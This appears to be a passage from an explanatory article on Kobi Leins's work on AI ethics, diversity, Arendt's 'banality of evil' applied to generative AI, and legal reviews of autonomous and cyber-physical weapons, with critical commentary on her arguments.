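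She treats diversity as part of the same subject and as a form of risk management, because outsiders notice harms that a uniform team misses. The best-known example is from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, two of the researchers Leins names, tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. One case of outsiders finding a problem does not show that diverse teams generally build safer systems, and Leins described the link between diversity and responsibility as a hypothesis that she had helped to research. She also wants independent funding for critics, many of whom are looking for work.

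Leins, Kaspersen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach took the argument about power furthest in *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023). Both terms in the title come from the philosopher Hannah Arendt. She concluded from the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, that ordinary people can do evil by obeying without thought. She called this the banality of evil, and used "radical evil" to mean treating human beings as superfluous.

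The three see banality in people who defer to generative AI, which can produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and in managers who blame a system for their own decisions, much as they already hide behind consultants. They see the beginnings of radical evil in the aim of making human effort redundant, since AI needs no salary or sick leave. They compare the rush to adopt AI with the use of leaded petrol to prevent engine knock, even though its inventor knew that lead was poisonous and less harmful remedies existed. They also reject the view of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that industry should write the first guardrails because nobody in government can get them right. They demand that generative AI wait until there are substantial guardrails that independent reviewers can check.

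They insist that AI developers are not like Eichmann and AI systems are not like gas chambers, and Leins later called the piece "pretty contested". Its weakness is that it moves from redundant work to redundant people. A washing machine makes effort redundant without denying anyone's worth, whereas the Nazis denied that their victims had any value. The three partly concede this when they write that eliminating jobs is arguably evil if displaced workers get no other means of living well. That is a serious argument about who receives the gains from AI, but it doesn't need a theory of evil.

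Arendt's former teacher Karl Jaspers raised a related objection in a 1946 letter to her, which Chignell discusses in *Evil, Unintelligibility, Radicality*. Jaspers warned that a guilt beyond all crime gives the criminal a kind of satanic greatness. Accusing a company of radical evil could similarly make it sound mighty, whereas a company accused of selling an untested product sounds negligent, and courts know how to deal with negligence.

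### Lawyers, machines and weapons

Cyber-physical systems are networks of software and machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as drones or driverless cars. In *New Technologies Symposium*, a post for the international law blog Opinio Juris, Leins (2019) argued that lawyers were badly prepared for them. At conferences she often met lawyers who didn't understand the individual technologies or imagine how they would connect. Specialists in peacetime law and in the laws of war also rarely exchanged ideas, though each group could learn from the other. She later gave a practical reason for them to do so, which was that companies that fear lawsuits may respond to a toxic material long before armies think about it.

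Leins distinguished between two kinds of legal problems. In the short term, companies undermine existing laws, such as those on privacy and competition. In the longer term, AI systems challenge assumptions behind the law. Administrative law, for example, is based on officials making decisions that citizens can understand and appeal. Leins asked what happens when no human is involved in the decision, and who is responsible for what an algorithm does.

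The post leaves these questions open, but the last is easier to answer than it looks, because ordinary law can assign responsibility to whoever uses a system. After Robodebt, for example, the government had to repay the money. It is harder to prove who knew what about a machine that several suppliers built.

Leins also wrote in the post that existing law "almost certainly" falls short for some of these technologies. By 2022 she was saying that new weapons need no new law. The two positions can be reconciled, since a law can apply to a technology and still protect people poorly, and the post was mostly about civilian life. She didn't explain this, though, and in a 2023 interview she said both that plenty of law covers AI and that Australia's Privacy Act was not fit for purpose.

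She said the same of the Article 36 review, the legal check that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires for any new weapon. Reviewers traditionally fire a bullet into a substance that behaves like flesh and measure the damage, but many newer technologies can't be tested this way. Leins told the United States Studies Centre that lawyers should not do the review alone and that scientists who depend on defence money can hardly judge the results independently. The review is also hard to time. When a university receives a defence grant, nobody may know yet what the weapon will be, and just before delivery the military has spent too much to want the weapon refused. Commanders also need advice during the fighting, and their lawyers often can't explain how the systems work.

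Anderson notes in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems-But Not Cyber-Weapons?* that proposals for autonomous weapons range from a complete pre-emptive ban to the existing review process. Leins's remarks put her nearer the second, but with a much stronger review. Each state would still judge its own weapons, because the treaty gives no outside body the power to check whether a review took place.
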